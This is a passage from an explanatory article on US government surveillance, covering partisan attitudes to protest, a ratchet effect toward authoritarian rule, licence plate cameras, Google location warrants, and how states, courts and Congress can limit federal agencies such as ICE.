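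They might not do so now. A different survey asked Democrats and Republicans whether they supported someone protesting without a permit against the opposing party. In late 2022, about 30% of each party said they did. By late 2025, with Trump back in office, support had risen above 40% among Democrats and fallen below 20% among Republicans. If opinions about surveillance follow the same pattern, a government's supporters will be the least likely to object when it watches its opponents, and a president who refused to leave office would depend on those same supporters.

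### The ratchet effect

Karpa and Rochlitz describe a ratchet effect in countries that swing between more and less authoritarian government. A working surveillance system makes it easier for a ruler to tighten control, and then helps to frighten the protesters who might have forced a return to less authoritarian government. Each swing towards authoritarian rule is therefore harder to reverse than the last. Karpa adds that nobody can be made to "un-have" data once it has been shared, and argues for firm limits on what governments collect.

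The cancellations are evidence against a strong form of this claim, since hundreds of places have given up working cameras within two years. But they happened where the police could not punish a council for voting against them, and the ratchet matters most where a government can punish its opponents. South Windsor, Connecticut, voted to remove its cameras and purge their data, but the purge does not delete any copies that other police forces have saved.

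The growth in warrants for Google's location records was broadly consistent with the ratchet effect. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the Supreme Court ruled, Google removed its central archive and began storing the records on users' devices instead. It says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google could presumably reverse this change without voters having any say.

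### Limits on a federal government

When a town removes its cameras, federal agents lose those records too, but only for that town's streets. The city of Newburgh voted to end its contract, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh kept its cameras, so a car driving from one to the other may still leave a record. The Border Patrol also has its own licence plate readers, and ICE can buy phone location data without asking any council.

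A state can do more because it controls all of its police. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state and local officers to carry out a federal programme, so a state can forbid its officers to run searches for ICE or share their logins, although it can't forbid ICE to run its own searches. It also can't do much about local officers who break the rule unnoticed, as some in California did.

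The Fourth Amendment and acts of Congress bind federal agents, so the administration has reason to care how courts apply the amendment to plate readers. It filed a statement supporting the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). But litigation is slow. Police obtained Chatrie's location in 2019 and the Supreme Court ruled on it seven years later, while a new president takes office about 11 weeks after an election. Judges can act much faster through emergency orders, and during 2026 they stopped the federal government from using its citizenship-checking tool and from obtaining many states' voter lists. The plaintiffs in those cases already knew about the systems they were challenging. The observers in Maine failed to get an emergency order in March because they did not yet have evidence of what agents were recording.

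Congress could ban the systems or forbid agencies to buy the data, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. But the president could veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, 11 more senators than the Democrats will have. The president could also veto a bill to take back the money that Congress gave ICE in 2025. ICE can spend that money without restrictions, according to Karpa, and even a government shutdown would not stop its operations.

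Deleting records limits federal agencies without needing their cooperation. If New Hampshire's police delete a licence plate record after three minutes, neither ICE nor a president who has just lost an election can obtain it from them with a subpoena a month later. But deletion works only for records the state can do without. A government has to keep driving-licence photographs, health insurance files and tax returns to function, and those are the records that link a face to a name and address.
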